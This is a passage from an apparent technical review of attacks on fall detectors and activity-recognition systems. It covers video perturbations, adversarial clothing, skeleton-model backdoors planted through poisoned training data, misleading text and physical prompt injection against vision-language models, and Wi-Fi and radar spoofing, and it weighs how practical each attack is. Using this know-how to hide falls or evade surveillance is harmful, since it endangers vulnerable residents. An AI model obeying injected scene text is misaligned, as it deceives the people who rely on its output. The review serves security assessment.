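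The case for replay is even stronger with pose data. A skeleton doesn't include the resident's face or clothing, the furniture or the daylight, so most of Li and colleagues' objections no longer apply. A few minutes of joint positions recorded earlier, when the resident sat in the same chair, would look normal to the server. An intruder on the network therefore has little need for the attacks that researchers have developed for pose data, though these are some of the most refined in the field.

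### When a hidden, selective change is worth the trouble

The attacker must be able to alter data between the sensor and the model but have no control over the settings or the alerts, because otherwise they could turn off fall alerts with much less work. For such an attacker, a perturbation has an advantage when other people rely on the system's normal output or when the recording has to survive. Someone who has planted a backdoor with a physical trigger doesn't need access to the stream.

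Suppose staff in a care home depend on a camera system that detects falls and also alerts them when residents get out of bed. A replayed video would stop the bed alerts, and the night shift would soon notice. A perturbation that hid only falls could run for weeks. Staff would still find residents on the floor, though, and after several missed falls they would probably complain to the manufacturer. The perturbation therefore suits an attacker who needs to hide one or two falls at a time they can't predict, and doesn't need the method to last.

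A claimant who stages a fall to sue the manufacturer has a better reason to make adversarial changes to the data, because replaying old footage would replace the clear video of the fall that they need as evidence. Their main difficulty is getting access to the model, unless they can buy the same device and practise on it. Repeating the fall until the detector misses one would still be easier, and would leave no altered data for an expert witness to find.

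A care home that wants to conceal falls might try to perturb the video so that its system misses them. If the system keeps only video of detected falls, as SafelyYou's does, a successful perturbation would also cause the footage to be deleted, and the deletion would look like routine privacy protection.

Operators use many road cameras to watch traffic as well as to receive alerts, so a frozen picture of a busy junction would quickly attract attention, particularly if the cars stopped moving while the signals changed. An intruder who wanted to keep one kind of action out of alerts or searches could leave the picture intact for everyone else. Li and colleagues' universal perturbation comes closest to what this intruder would need, because it can run continuously. However, the intruder would have to build it for the authority's own model, and the action would still be visible in the recording.

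## Can someone in front of the camera fool it?

Someone who can't tamper with the video stream can still change what the camera records by altering the lighting, the objects in view or their own clothes. The strongest evidence is for clothes that stop software from detecting the wearer. Attacks that leave the person detectable but change the recognised action have worked less reliably in real rooms, and their test videos mostly look very different from home or roadside camera footage.

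### Flickering light

A lamp can alter almost every pixel of a picture at once. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2021) used this to attack I3D, an action recognition model that takes 90 frames at a time. For each frame, they chose one change each in red, green and blue and applied it to the whole picture, so a single frame shows only a slight tint. The attacker therefore chooses only 270 numbers, although the clip has about 13.5 million values. By the rough estimate used earlier, a chosen flicker has only about 16 times the effect of a random one of the same size, so it has to be fairly large to work.

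Pony and colleagues ran their main tests in software, with full knowledge of the model. They added the same flicker to clips from Kinetics-400, a public set of videos covering 400 human actions, excluding those that I3D already misclassified. They also tried three kinds of random flicker with the same maximum strength. The limit in the table is a share of the full brightness range, so 20% allows a change of up to 51 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, about five times what Li and colleagues allowed.

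| Largest change allowed | Clips fooled by the chosen flicker | Clips fooled by the strongest random flicker |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 12% |
| 10% | 58% | 24% |
| 15% | 78% | 34% |
| 20% | 93% | 48% |

An attacker in a room doesn't know when the model starts a new clip. A version of the flicker that works from any starting point fooled I3D on 83% of clips. Its average change was slightly larger than that of the 93% version, and Pony and colleagues don't give its maximum change, so not knowing the timing may lower the success rate by more than ten percentage points for the same amount of change.

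Random flicker deserves as much attention as flicker designed to fool the model, because at the 20% limit, someone who knew nothing about I3D could have fooled it on almost half the clips by flashing a light of random colours. Someone who knew the model could have fooled it on roughly twice as many. A flicker built on one of three other models fooled another of the three on 56% to 75% of clips, 12 to 17 percentage points more than the strongest random flicker. All three had the same basic design, though, so this is an easy test of whether an attack transfers between models.

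Pony and colleagues then moved to a real room with a colour-changing bulb. In one example, they recorded the scene beforehand and prepared a flicker for it. While the bulb flickered, I3D's label for a person ironing changed to "drawing", after a delay as the altered frames filled the model's 90-frame memory. They also showed examples of a universal flicker, prepared without knowing the scene or the action. They reported no success rate for these demonstrations, and none of the figures in the table measure how often a lamp would fool a camera.

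A real lamp doesn't reproduce the software version well. The software added the same amount of light everywhere, but a lamp lights a nearby chair more than the far wall and changes a white sheet more than a dark carpet. Daylight further weakens the lamp's effect. A thermal camera like the one in the Junca and Junca prototype records heat, so coloured light should hardly affect it.

People can also see the universal flicker. Pony and colleagues suggest that this matters less where nobody is watching, or where a viewer would blame a faulty lamp. But an attacker who wants to hide an unplanned fall has to keep the light flickering until the fall happens, so the resident would have to live with it. The most conceivable attacker is an abusive partner who already controls the smart bulbs, and such a partner can usually just ignore the alert. On a road in daylight, a lamp strong enough to tint the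 whole picture would be too conspicuous. At night, flashing lights from ambulances and roadworks are normal, so it would be worth testing whether they cause errors without an attacker.

### A printed pattern on an object

A printed pattern has to work from whatever angle the camera happens to see it. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Across Viewpoints and Time*, tested a method called TARA, which produces one texture for use in many different videos. The basic problem is to find the texture δ that raises the model's average error:

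$$\max_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F(\tilde X_i(\delta;\gamma_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

Here F is the model, y_i is the correct answer for clip i, and X̃_i is that clip with the texture in place. The term γ_i describes how the texture appears in each frame, including its position, its tilt and any part that a hand covers. Unlike the formula for faint perturbations, this one puts no limit on how visible the texture is. A change that fools the model in one clip may help it in another, so TARA first looks for a texture that pushes the model's internal descriptions of many clips towards each other and away from the originals, then adjusts it to cause wrong answers.

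Xia and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of each model and tested three tasks: naming the action in a video (recognition), predicting the next action from what came before (anticipation), and generating future video frames. For recognition and anticipation, they digitally inserted the texture on a surface they had tracked through the video, then counted how many correct answers became wrong. All the clips in the table were new to the attack.

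| Task and model | Plain black texture | Random texture | TARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation, V-JEPA2-L | 3.3% | 4.7% | 26.1% |
| Anticipation, V-JEPA2.1-B | 5.0% | 5.5% | 67.1% |
| Anticipation, AVT-B | 5.0% | 6.1% | 30.0% |
| **Anticipation, average** | 4.4% | 5.4% | 41.1% |
| Recognition, V-JEPA2-L | 5.6% | 4.9% | 34.7% |
| Recognition, VideoMAE-B | 10.8% | 1.8% | 17.7% |
| Recognition, InternVideo2 | 2.9% | 0.3% | 25.7% |
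| **Recognition, average** | 6.4% | 2.3% | 26.0% |

The controls show that TARA does more than cover part of the picture, but its advantage is small for VideoMAE-B, where a plain black circle made 10.8% of the correct answers wrong. The anticipation average also depends heavily on one vulnerable model, V-JEPA2.1-B, and AVT-B's 30% is based on only 60 clips.

For a more realistic test, Xia and colleagues recorded 348 real-world clips. When they inserted the texture digitally, TARA turned 26% or 50% of correct recognition answers wrong, depending on the model, and 32% or 59% of correct anticipation answers. They then printed the texture and filmed it on real objects, comparing each recording with a matching one that had a white patch in the same place. On V-JEPA2-L, the only model in the printed tests, the attack succeeded 28.2% of the time for recognition and 32.1% for anticipation. Two takes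 of an action are never identical, so some of those errors might have occurred without the texture. Still, the texture kept working after it was printed and filmed, the step at which physical attacks are usually feared to fail.

The printed attack is also far from dependable. A white-box attacker with a specially designed texture still failed on about seven actions in ten.

It is hard to say whether a fall detector would do better or worse. Nearly two-thirds of the public clips come from EPIC-KITCHENS-100, filmed by people cooking with cameras on their heads. The rest come from Something-Something V2, which shows people handling objects, often in close-up. In both, the hands and the object fill much of the picture, and the texture is on or near what defines the action. A home camera near the ceiling records the whole body, and the evidence for a fall is how that body moves.

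The difference grows with distance. On the roadside camera described earlier, a circle 10 centimetres wide at 20 metres would span about 9 of the 1,080 pixel rows, or about 2 if software shrank the whole frame to 256 rows. An attacker could print something larger, but blur already weakened TARA in simulated tests. Software that crops the frame to the area around each person would also remove a texture on a wall or cupboard.

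A fixed camera makes the attack easier in one way, because the cupboard stays in the same place in every frame. The attacker could design a texture for that room and wouldn't need one that works from a constantly moving view. Someone who lives there could hang it as a picture and leave it up for months. Nobody seems to have measured whether such a picture would hide a fall. The 41.1% figure doesn't apply, because it is for predicting the next action and a fall alarm detects something that has already happened. The Vienna crossing cameras are closer to prediction, since they are used to judge whether a pedestrian wants to cross.

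### Clothes that hide the wearer

Many action recognition systems work in stages. A detector draws a box around each person, the software follows that box from frame to frame, and a second model classifies the movement inside it. If the detector misses a person, the second model has nothing to classify, so that person can fall, run or climb a fence without the system labeling the action at all.

Clothes can make a detector miss the person wearing them. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed two people turning in circles. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, missed the wearer in 96% of the images. The same clothes succeeded more than 64% of the time against each of nine versions of the detector with added defences. In a digital test, the undefended detector worked well on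 people in random patterns, so the attacker needs a pattern designed to fool it.

Later work addresses some obvious weaknesses. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports a camouflage design that succeeded more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) aims to hide a person throughout a video, not just in single frames. To make the pattern less conspicuous, *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) describes clothes whose pattern stays hidden until the wearer warms it, then appears within 50 seconds. In a street test, a detector missed the wearer but found the people nearby.

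Adding a thermal camera doesn't automatically solve the problem. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports that clothes worn by five volunteers evaded several detectors that combine visible and thermal images, at different distances and angles.

All these tests measured whether a detector found a person, so their success rates are not rates of missed actions. If a detector missed the wearer in 96% of images and the misses were evenly scattered, it would still find them in about one frame a second on a camera running at 30 frames per second. Software that fills gaps between detections might still follow the person, but software that requires several detections in a row would lose them. The misses probably cluster, because a pattern may work well from one side and badly from another. Nguyen and colleagues also point out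 that clothing bends with the body and that several cameras may film the same person from different positions.

Falls add complications. Zhang and colleagues filmed people standing and turning, but someone on the floor has crumpled clothes and may be half hidden by a bed. A ceiling camera shows mostly the head and shoulders of someone upright, then the whole body after a fall. A system that classifies the entire picture doesn't depend on a person detector. C3D can work that way, and the Junca and Junca prototype does.

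The attack is more useful against home security cameras than against fall alarms because, as the survey of products showed, most cameras only have to recognise that a person is there, and the clothes prevent this. A burglar might wear them to suppress a "person" alert, but this would work only if the pattern fools the camera's own detector and general motion alerts are off. It is uncertain whether the pattern would fool that detector, since Zhang and colleagues designed the clothes to work against models that anyone can download.

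Adversarial clothing affects only the detection of the person wearing it, which rules out some of the worst road scenarios. An attacker can't stop a crossing's camera system from detecting an older man unless he puts on the shirt. A carer, however, chooses what some residents wear. A patterned dressing gown would go wherever the resident went, so the carer wouldn't need to know when a fall was coming. But the carer would need a pattern that works on that detector, and a gown strange enough to work might also be strange enough for relatives to ask about.

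For a resident like Kate, who was living under her partner's cameras, the clothes would offer little. Her partner would see them.

### A body movement that triggers a backdoor

Sideways bending can also trigger a backdoor planted in a model. In *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) made a skeleton model give one fixed label whenever a person adds a certain movement to whatever they are doing. In their illustration, a person mimes shooting a gun while bending sideways, and the model labels the action "salute".

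The attacker needs to alter some of the recordings used for training, but doesn't need to know the model or control the training process. A computer adds the trigger movement to existing skeletons, turning the joints in a way a real body could, and the attacker changes the label to the one they want. A model trained on the altered set learns to connect the movement with that label. The attacker's goal has two parts:

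$$\max_{T}\; P\big(f(T(S))=y_t\big)+P\big(f(S)=y\big)$$

f is the model after training on the altered data, S is an ordinary recording, and T(S) is the same recording with the trigger added. The first term is the chance that the trigger produces the attacker's label y_t. The second is the chance that an ordinary recording still gets its correct label y. Without the second term, the model might perform so badly in testing that its developer would look for the cause.

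Zheng and colleagues largely achieved both. Altering 2% of the training recordings in NTU RGB+D, the standard set of 60 actions, lowered one model's accuracy on ordinary recordings from 90.7% to about 90.5%. They then had people perform the triggers in front of a Kinect, a camera that records skeletons directly. The ranges below cover three models, each trained on three datasets.

| Trigger movement | Physical success, 1% of training data altered | Physical success, 2% altered | Digital success, 2% altered |
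|---|---|---|---|
| Nodding | 25–50% | 50–80% | 89–100% |
| Bending sideways | 66–83% | 86–95% | 90–100% |
| Crossing the hands in front | 57–76% | 82–93% | 90–100% |

Real performances worked less well than simulated ones, particularly for nodding, which moves only a small part of the skeleton. The larger movements lost little of their effect. This is better physical evidence than there is for the flickering lamp, because the researchers counted successes and the trigger doesn't depend on precise lighting or a printer.

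An attacker who changes labels risks being caught, since anyone reviewing the data might notice a "salute" that shows a man drinking. Zheng and colleagues therefore tried a version of the attack that alters only recordings already labeled as the target action. Even when they altered 90% of those recordings, the attack's success rate in digital tests stayed below 80%. In a dataset of 60 equally common actions, the altered recordings would be only 1.5% of the training data.

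The attacker's main obstacle is getting altered recordings into the training data. The attacker might work for the manufacturer, be a contractor who supplies recordings, or tamper with a public dataset that the manufacturer downloads. Small datasets are more vulnerable. If a company trained a fall detector on 2,000 staged movements, 2% would be 40 recordings, which one contractor could easily supply. But if the manufacturer trains the model only on its own carefully controlled recordings, an outsider can't add altered ones.

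The person on camera also has to perform the trigger. A claimant staging a fall could do that, and so could a thief who wants to hide a break-in from a road camera. An abusive carer couldn't rely on it, because the resident doesn't know the trigger, so the patterned cushion imagined earlier would suit the carer better.

Common movements are also awkward triggers because people can set off the backdoor unintentionally. People nod all the time and often bend sideways when they lose their balance, so a fall detector with either backdoor might miss real falls at random, including in homes the attacker never meant to target. Those misses could lead the manufacturer to investigate. High accuracy on standard test recordings doesn't rule this out, because accuracy over dozens of labelled actions is weak evidence of how often people make the trigger movement in a year of ordinary life.

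### Misleading text in the scene

Models that describe video in words can also read words in the picture, so an attacker can use a written sign to mislead them, without any optimisation. This matters for home cameras that write descriptions and for newer monitoring designs. In *MoG-VLM* (2026), for instance, one model describes frames and a second labels them normal or anomalous from the text alone. The listed anomalies include falls and car collisions. If a sign misled the first model, the second could not check the description against the picture.

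In *When Text Hijacks Vision*, Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when text contradicts a video. They asked multiple-choice questions about the actions, objects, positions and timing in each clip, and the false text supported one of the wrong answers. For example, a video of someone securing wooden beams might carry the words "a person cutting metal".

With contradictory text on screen, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 60% to 73% of questions correctly, depending on the video collection. Four open models, as released, scored 12% to 50%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the lowest scores show that the false text misled those models. Gemini's accuracy was almost the same, at 60% to 74%, across the whole benchmark, which also includes videos with true text or no text. Most of its errors may therefore have come from hard questions rather than the false text.

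Qi and colleagues added the text digitally to every frame. A sign in a room would be smaller, might be at an angle, and could be blocked by somebody walking past. Tests with real signs have mostly used photographs. For *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues collected 1,162 real-world images containing misleading words and found that models with larger language components were less vulnerable. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, reports an average accuracy loss of 26% on that collection across 99 models.

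Text can also give the model an instruction instead of a false description, a method known as prompt injection. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) placed such text in real scenes, without access to the model, and filmed it with a camera on a ground vehicle. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, even with changes in distance, lighting and the angle of the text. The rate is high for an attacker with so little knowledge, but a vehicle can move closer to the text, which a camera fixed under the eaves can't do. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a paper on smart glasses, notes that research on text in physical surroundings is still limited.

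None of these experiments tested a fixed home or traffic camera. Researchers have started to ask whether general models can do the monitoring at all. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite label one-second clips as anomalous or not. It varied the wording of the operator's instructions but did not test the effect of text in the scene. An inexpensive direct test could use the same staged falls with no sign, a neutral sign and a misleading sign, and count the missed alerts.

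Whether a printed image can fool the system may depend on the sensor. Ordinary print is nearly the same temperature as the paper around it, so a poster in the bedroom would probably look blank on the thermal camera in the Junca and Junca prototype. A colour camera at the front door could easily pick up print, so a courier's logo on a burglar's jacket might lead the system to wrongly describe a delivery, as in the earlier hypothetical example. The same jacket would probably fool the householder too.

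Text is common in road footage because it appears on vans, buses and shopfronts. If a search for people by description relied on a model that was easily misled by text, words on a T-shirt might put the wrong person in the results. This would be more useful for wasting an investigator's time than for hiding, because an officer who opened the footage would see at once what the person was doing.

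## Can Wi-Fi and radar sensing be fooled?

Researchers have fooled both Wi-Fi and radar sensing. A Wi-Fi receiver measures whatever mixture of signals reaches its antenna, so the best Wi-Fi experiments could fool the device without touching it. In one set of trials, a panel that reflects radio waves made recognition models classify about 96% of falls as walking. But the panel was only a metre from the transmitter, and it would probably do nothing to hide a burglar from the motion sensing that internet providers offer.

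### How movement changes a Wi-Fi signal

Radio waves travel from a router to a receiver along many paths. Some go straight there, some bounce off walls and furniture, and some bounce off people. Channel state information describes the combined effect:

$$H(f,t)=H_s(f)+\sum_{p} a_p(t)\,e^{-j2\pi f\tau_p(t)}$$

H is the channel at frequency f and time t, and H_s covers all the static paths. Each term in the sum is a path that bounces off a moving body, with reflection strength a_p and travel time τ_p. The exponential gives the wave's phase, or where it is in its cycle, when it arrives. When a person moves, the path length and phase change, so the reflected wave alternately strengthens and partly cancels the static waves.

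At 5 GHz, one wavelength is 6 centimetres. If the path of a signal reflecting off someone's body shortens by 1.5 metres per second, it loses 25 wavelengths per second, so the received signal rises and falls 25 times a second. This is a frequency shift of 25 hertz. Walking produces a long, repeating pattern of shifts, while a fall produces a short burst. Many recognition systems plot the shifts over time and classify the plot.

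The receiver measures only the total. An attacker who adds another changing path, H_m, gives it this instead:

$$H=H_s+H_d+H_m$$

H_d stands for all the signal paths that reflect off the resident's body. The measurement contains nothing that identifies H_m as false, so the attacker can change the input without breaking into the receiver or the network.

### A panel that imitates walking

*RISiren* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) added such a path with a metasurface, a flat panel about 35 centimetres square with 256 small reflecting elements. The panel transmits no signal of its own, so a search for unauthorised transmitters wouldn't find it. It alternates between reflecting strongly towards the receiver and reflecting almost nothing, which makes the received signal rise and fall as if a body were moving. Repeating that cycle 20 times a second adds a frequency shift of 20 hertz.

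The researchers timed the switching to imitate walking because walking is sustained, repetitive and distinctive to most recognition systems. The false walking signal then drowns out the signal from the real fall. This attack differs from the faint perturbations in earlier sections, which exploit a particular model's mistakes. Even a model that recognized walking perfectly might report walking here, so making it robust to small perturbations may not help much.

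Jiang and colleagues rebuilt five classifiers from three published designs as targets. Without an attack, the classifiers correctly recognised 88% to 97% of activities. Seven volunteers aged 19 to 46 then staged falls while the panel was running. In the main test, all five classifiers labelled the falls as walking more than 94% of the time. Random reflection settings caused this error only 22% of the time, and two cruder switching patterns stayed below 50%, so the attack depends on the design of the signal and not just on the panel's presence.

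The results were much less impressive when conditions were harder:

| Condition | Average success |
|---|---|
| Panel 1 metre from the transmitter | 95% |
| Panel behind a sheet of glass, foam, wood, cardboard or plastic | Above 80% |
| Receiver up to 10 degrees away from where the panel was aimed | 78% |
| Panel 7 metres from the transmitter | 67% |
| Three receivers instead of one | Above 50% |
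| Panel 10 metres from the transmitter | 10% |

Jiang and colleagues give the maximum range as 10 metres, but at that distance nine attacks in ten failed. They describe the attack as working through walls, but they tested it with sheets of material between the panel and a transmitter a metre away. They argue that plasterboard, common in hospitals and nursing homes, weakens the signal less than the wood and glass they tried. That is reasonable for a thin partition, but brick or concrete would usually block more of the signal.

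The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model, but does need a panel built for the right frequency band, a hiding place near the transmitter and a rough idea of the receiver's direction. The receiver also has to stay where it is. A panel of this size could be hidden behind a picture. Someone with access to the resident's bedroom can usually interfere with the alarm more simply, so the panel would be more useful to a neighbour, if the router is against a thin shared wall.

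Timing is also a problem, because a panel that runs all the time makes the system report somebody walking even when the room is empty. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding a small motion sensor that wakes the panel when somebody moves, but the panel still can't distinguish a fall from other movement. In their tests, it also made the system classify sitting, standing up and stooping as walking, and they leave a more selective attack to future work. A relative checking an activity log would see no record of the resident sitting down. A product that reports only falls would be a better target because it wouldn't show these errors.

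### Interference from a smart-home radio

Many smart bulbs and sensors use ZigBee, a low-power radio protocol that shares the 2.4 GHz band with Wi-Fi. A Wi-Fi receiver can't decode ZigBee messages, but some of their energy ends up in its estimate of the channel. In *IS-WARS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues use this interference as an attack. The attacker listens to the Wi-Fi traffic, then adjusts the power, position and movement of a ZigBee device until the interference is strong enough to change the recognised activity but too weak to stop Wi-Fi packets getting through. A jammer would block the connection, which may make the owner suspicious.

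The researchers used two phones 1.5 metres apart in a 3 by 5 metre room and targeted their own neural network. It recognised 93% of clean samples and 53% of attacked ones. Random guessing among four or five activities would be right only 20% to 25% of the time, so the network still did better than chance under attack, although the researchers call 53% close to a random guess.

The study's most useful comparison is with an innocent ZigBee device, such as a badly placed light bulb, whose ordinary traffic lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points, to 76%. The attack lowered accuracy by 40 points but was harder to notice, because 84% of packets still arrived, compared with 88% normally and 49% with the innocent device. A network engineer looking for the source of the trouble would probably suspect the innocent device.

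RISiren makes the system classify a fall as an activity the attacker has chosen. IS-WARS mostly makes the system unreliable, but its errors follow a pattern. The network misclassified "rest" 61% of the time, usually as some kind of hand movement, because interference adds fluctuations to a signal that should be steady. Huang, Zhang and colleagues didn't test falls, but their result suggests a way to suppress some fall alarms. If an alarm sounds only after the person has stayed still on the floor, interference that looks like movement could prevent it by making the person appear to have got up.

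### Changing the signal at the router

To estimate the channel, a receiver relies on a part of each Wi-Fi packet that it knows in advance. If the router secretly adds a signal B to that known signal, X, the receiver calculates (leaving out noise)

$$\hat H=\frac{H(X+B)}{X}=H\left(1+\frac{B}{X}\right)$$

When B is a tenth of X, the channel seems 10% stronger even though nothing in the room has changed. Whoever controls the router can vary B from packet to packet to make the receiver measure movements that never happened.

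*Practical adversarial attack on WiFi sensing* reports 90% success against activity recognition with this kind of attack, in tests with 35 participants over three months. The attack also succeeded 84% of the time against a system that identifies users by Wi-Fi sensing.

*Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (Kim, Panchagatti et al., 2026) proposes using residents' own router to protect them from a device in the home that secretly works out what they are doing. The system, GRAW, uses the router to spoil the device's measurements. GRAW has no information about the device, including which model the device uses, how many measurements the model takes at a time, or when one batch ends and the next begins.

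Li and colleagues solved a similar timing problem for video by preparing one perturbation that works from any starting point. GRAW instead generates its perturbation during the activity. Its developers first train a substitute model on labelled Wi-Fi recordings and calculate perturbations that fool it over a whole activity. A second network then learns to imitate those perturbations from only the most recent measurements, because the router must act before the activity ends. This network updates the perturbation up to 50 times a second, fast enough to keep up with a person walking.

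Kim and colleagues report that GRAW was the only attack of this kind that reduced the accuracy of all seven models they tested to the level of random choice. Most of that evidence comes from recorded datasets. In a live radio test, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time and barely disturbed communication, with 99.7% of packets arriving. The added signal was strong, with about 40% of the power of the part of the packet it altered.

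A household can't just download GRAW. Ordinary Wi-Fi chips don't let software alter the known part of the packet, so the researchers used programmable radios. GRAW also needs labelled recordings of the activities it is meant to hide. It would be no use to someone whose own router does the sensing. WiFi Motion, for example, works on a router that Comcast provides, and changing the signals that the router sends wouldn't necessarily affect what it measures in the signals coming back.

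| Attack | What the attacker controls | What they must know | Result in live tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISiren | A panel near the transmitter | Rough direction of the receiver; frequency band | Falls reported as walking about 96% of the time at 1 metre |
| IS-WARS | A ZigBee device nearby | Wi-Fi channel; disputed beyond that | Accuracy down from 93% to 53% |
| GRAW | The router's transmitted signal | Labelled examples of the activities, but nothing about the target | Wrong answers more than 50% of the time |

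Kim and colleagues list IS-WARS as requiring knowledge of the target's classifier, while Huang, Zhang and colleagues say their attacker needs only the Wi-Fi channel and measurements anyone nearby could take. Both are partly right. The attacker never sees the model, but has to assume something about the features it uses for recognition, because the method looks for interference that shifts those features by a certain amount.

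### When a perturbation has to obey physics

Much of the other research on Wi-Fi models alters the measurements in software, where any number can change independently of its neighbours, unlike in a real radio channel. In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) measured how much this difference matters by attacking five kinds of model with and without rules that imitate a real channel. The rules require neighbouring frequency bands to change together, the perturbation to vary smoothly over time, and nearby antennas to receive related signals. A further penalty keeps the altered measurements close to normal ones.

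The experiments used two collections of activity recordings, one from a controlled laboratory and one from commercial devices, including Apple and Google smart speakers, in ordinary surroundings. An attack counted as a success if it made the system identify any wrong activity.

| Attack | Laboratory data, no physical limits | Laboratory data, physical limits | Commercial devices, no physical limits | Commercial devices, physical limits |
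|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 53.5% | 27.1% | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Transfer from another model | 8.8% | 3.5% | 14.4% | 5.0% |
| Universal perturbation | 59.1% | 30.3% | 72.3% | 20.5% |

The universal perturbations seem surprisingly strong beside the white-box attacks, which tailor a change to each recording, mainly because the rows cover different perturbation strengths. The white-box and transfer figures are averages over four limits on the perturbation's energy, from 0.01% to about 32% of the signal's energy. The limit for all the universal perturbations was 10%. The averages also don't show the large differences between models. The simplest type was the hardest to fool on average, and two of the more complex ones were the easiest.

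The transfer row applies to an attacker without access to the target model. Realistic perturbations built on the attacker's own model succeeded only 3.5% to 5% of the time. Even the white-box attacker usually failed under physical limits.

These results are consistent with RISiren's 95% if weak perturbations mostly fail over the air and strong imitations often work. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe their digital attack without physical limits as an upper bound on what interference can do, but the bound applies only to perturbations within their energy limits. Jiang and colleagues set no such limit in RISiren. They made the false signal as strong as the panel allowed, to overpower the real one, and any signal that a real panel reflects is physically possible. GRAW's live test also used more power, relative to the signal, than the strongest perturbation Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested.

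The low figures are also somewhat uncertain. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes never sent the altered signals over the air, and their rules only approximate a real channel. The rules also make perturbations harder to find, so a better search might find some that theirs missed. Still, the drop from 75.4% to 19.3% is large enough to cast doubt on whether any Wi-Fi attack result obtained purely in software predicts what would happen in a real room.

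### Radar

A radar unit measures its own echoes, so an attacker has to produce an echo that makes sense. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, give the formula that links a chirp's echo to distance:

$$f_{IF}=\frac{2dS}{c}$$

Here f_IF is the difference in frequency between the chirp and its echo, d is the distance to the object, S is how quickly the chirp's frequency rises and c is the speed of light. If an attacker sends the echo back 20 billionths of a second late, the radar places the object 3 metres further away. To fake a person convincingly, the attacker must also get the speed and angle right. An attacker targeting a Wi-Fi system with a single receiver has fewer properties to fake.

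Passive reflectors avoid some of this difficulty because they return real echoes from real positions. Researchers have used metal reflectors to trigger a backdoor in a radar activity recognition model. Others have used an array of reflectors to hide a walking intruder from a commercially available radar, both indoors and outdoors. The concealment depended heavily on how the radar was configured, and some configurations resisted it. Like the adversarial clothes in the last section, this second attack targets person detection rather than action recognition.

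Most attacks on radar activity models have changed the data rather than the physical scene. One example is a universal perturbation for millimetre-wave radar, the short-wavelength type common in homes. It is a fixed pattern of numbers that, when added to different processed recordings, pushes them towards one label of the attacker's choice. However, the attacker has to get the pattern into the data, and it doesn't correspond to any obvious object that they could put in a room.

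A radar model can be fooled through padding, the extra frames that software adds to short recordings because many models need a fixed length. In *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues changed a radar model's answer by altering only the padding. This is a striking flaw, because the model should have learned to ignore padding, but it poses little threat to a real home. The software adds the padding after the radar has finished recording, so no signal in the room can alter it directly, and an intruder who can edit the padding can presumably edit the rest of the recording too.

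### Motion sensors on sale

None of these studies attacked a finished activity recognition or motion-sensing product. Several used off-the-shelf equipment, such as phones, Wi-Fi cards and radar units, and Gopalakrishnan and Hailes used recordings from commercial smart-home devices. But the researchers built the recognition models themselves or reconstructed published ones. Jiang and colleagues justify their target partly by saying that Verizon had recently deployed Wi-Fi fall detection. If they mean Home Awareness, that service detected movement, not falls.

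The difference matters because most of these attacks add movement to the signal, so an attack with a 95% success rate against a fall classifier can achieve nothing against a simple motion sensor. Suppose RISiren works perfectly in a home with such a sensor. When the resident falls, the panel makes the fall look like walking, and the customer gets the same notification that something moved as they would have without the panel.

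Hiding movement altogether is much harder. The attacker would have to produce a reflection equal and opposite to the one from the body, so that H_m cancels H_d. At 5 GHz, if the length of the attacker's path is off by 1 centimetre, the receiver still detects as much movement as before, and a larger error can make it detect more. If the path off a burglar's body is changing by 1.5 metres per second, the attacker has less than 7 milliseconds to correct each centimetre. They would have to do this for every path off every moving limb, at every receiver, so jamming the Wi-Fi is much easier.

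The notification rules may be easier to exploit than the radio signal. WiFi Motion, at least in an earlier release, sent only one notification for continuous movement. If something triggered the sensor continuously from before a burglary until after it, the customer would get one alert at the start and none when the burglar came in. A false signal could do this, but so could an excited dog or perhaps a fan. Only a test on the product could settle whether the current version works this way and whether a fan would be enough.

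False alerts are easier for the same reason. Anything that makes the channel fluctuate might set off a motion sensor, so an attacker doesn't need to imitate a particular activity or know the company's algorithm. To set off a fall detector, they would have to imitate a fall. Jiang and colleagues made their panel produce signals resembling jumping, stooping and standing up, but didn't test whether it could cause a false fall alarm.

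The low transfer rates suggest that keeping the algorithm secret gives commercial products some protection against attacks tailored to a model. Secrecy would give less protection against RISiren, which fooled five classifiers without using any knowledge of them. But those five all came from published research and relied on similar features, and a company may process its signals quite differently. Commercial systems may also use several devices at once. WiFi Motion can use up to three, and RISiren's success rate dropped to little more than half with three receivers.

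If an internet provider added fall detection to its routers, these attacks would become much more relevant, because whether anyone came to help would depend on the label. RISiren would be the obvious attack to test on the product first, since it needs no access to the company's model and has already worked on staged falls.

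## How does the risk compare with ordinary errors and simple sabotage?

Ordinary errors almost certainly cause far more missed falls and breakdowns than adversarial attacks do. In the field evidence below, a phone-based fall detector missed about one fall in four and motorway radar missed about one stopped vehicle in seven, apparently without anyone trying to fool them. But overall figures like these are a poor guide to the danger facing a person targeted by an attacker, or a million homes that depend on one supplier.

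### Fall detectors outside the laboratory

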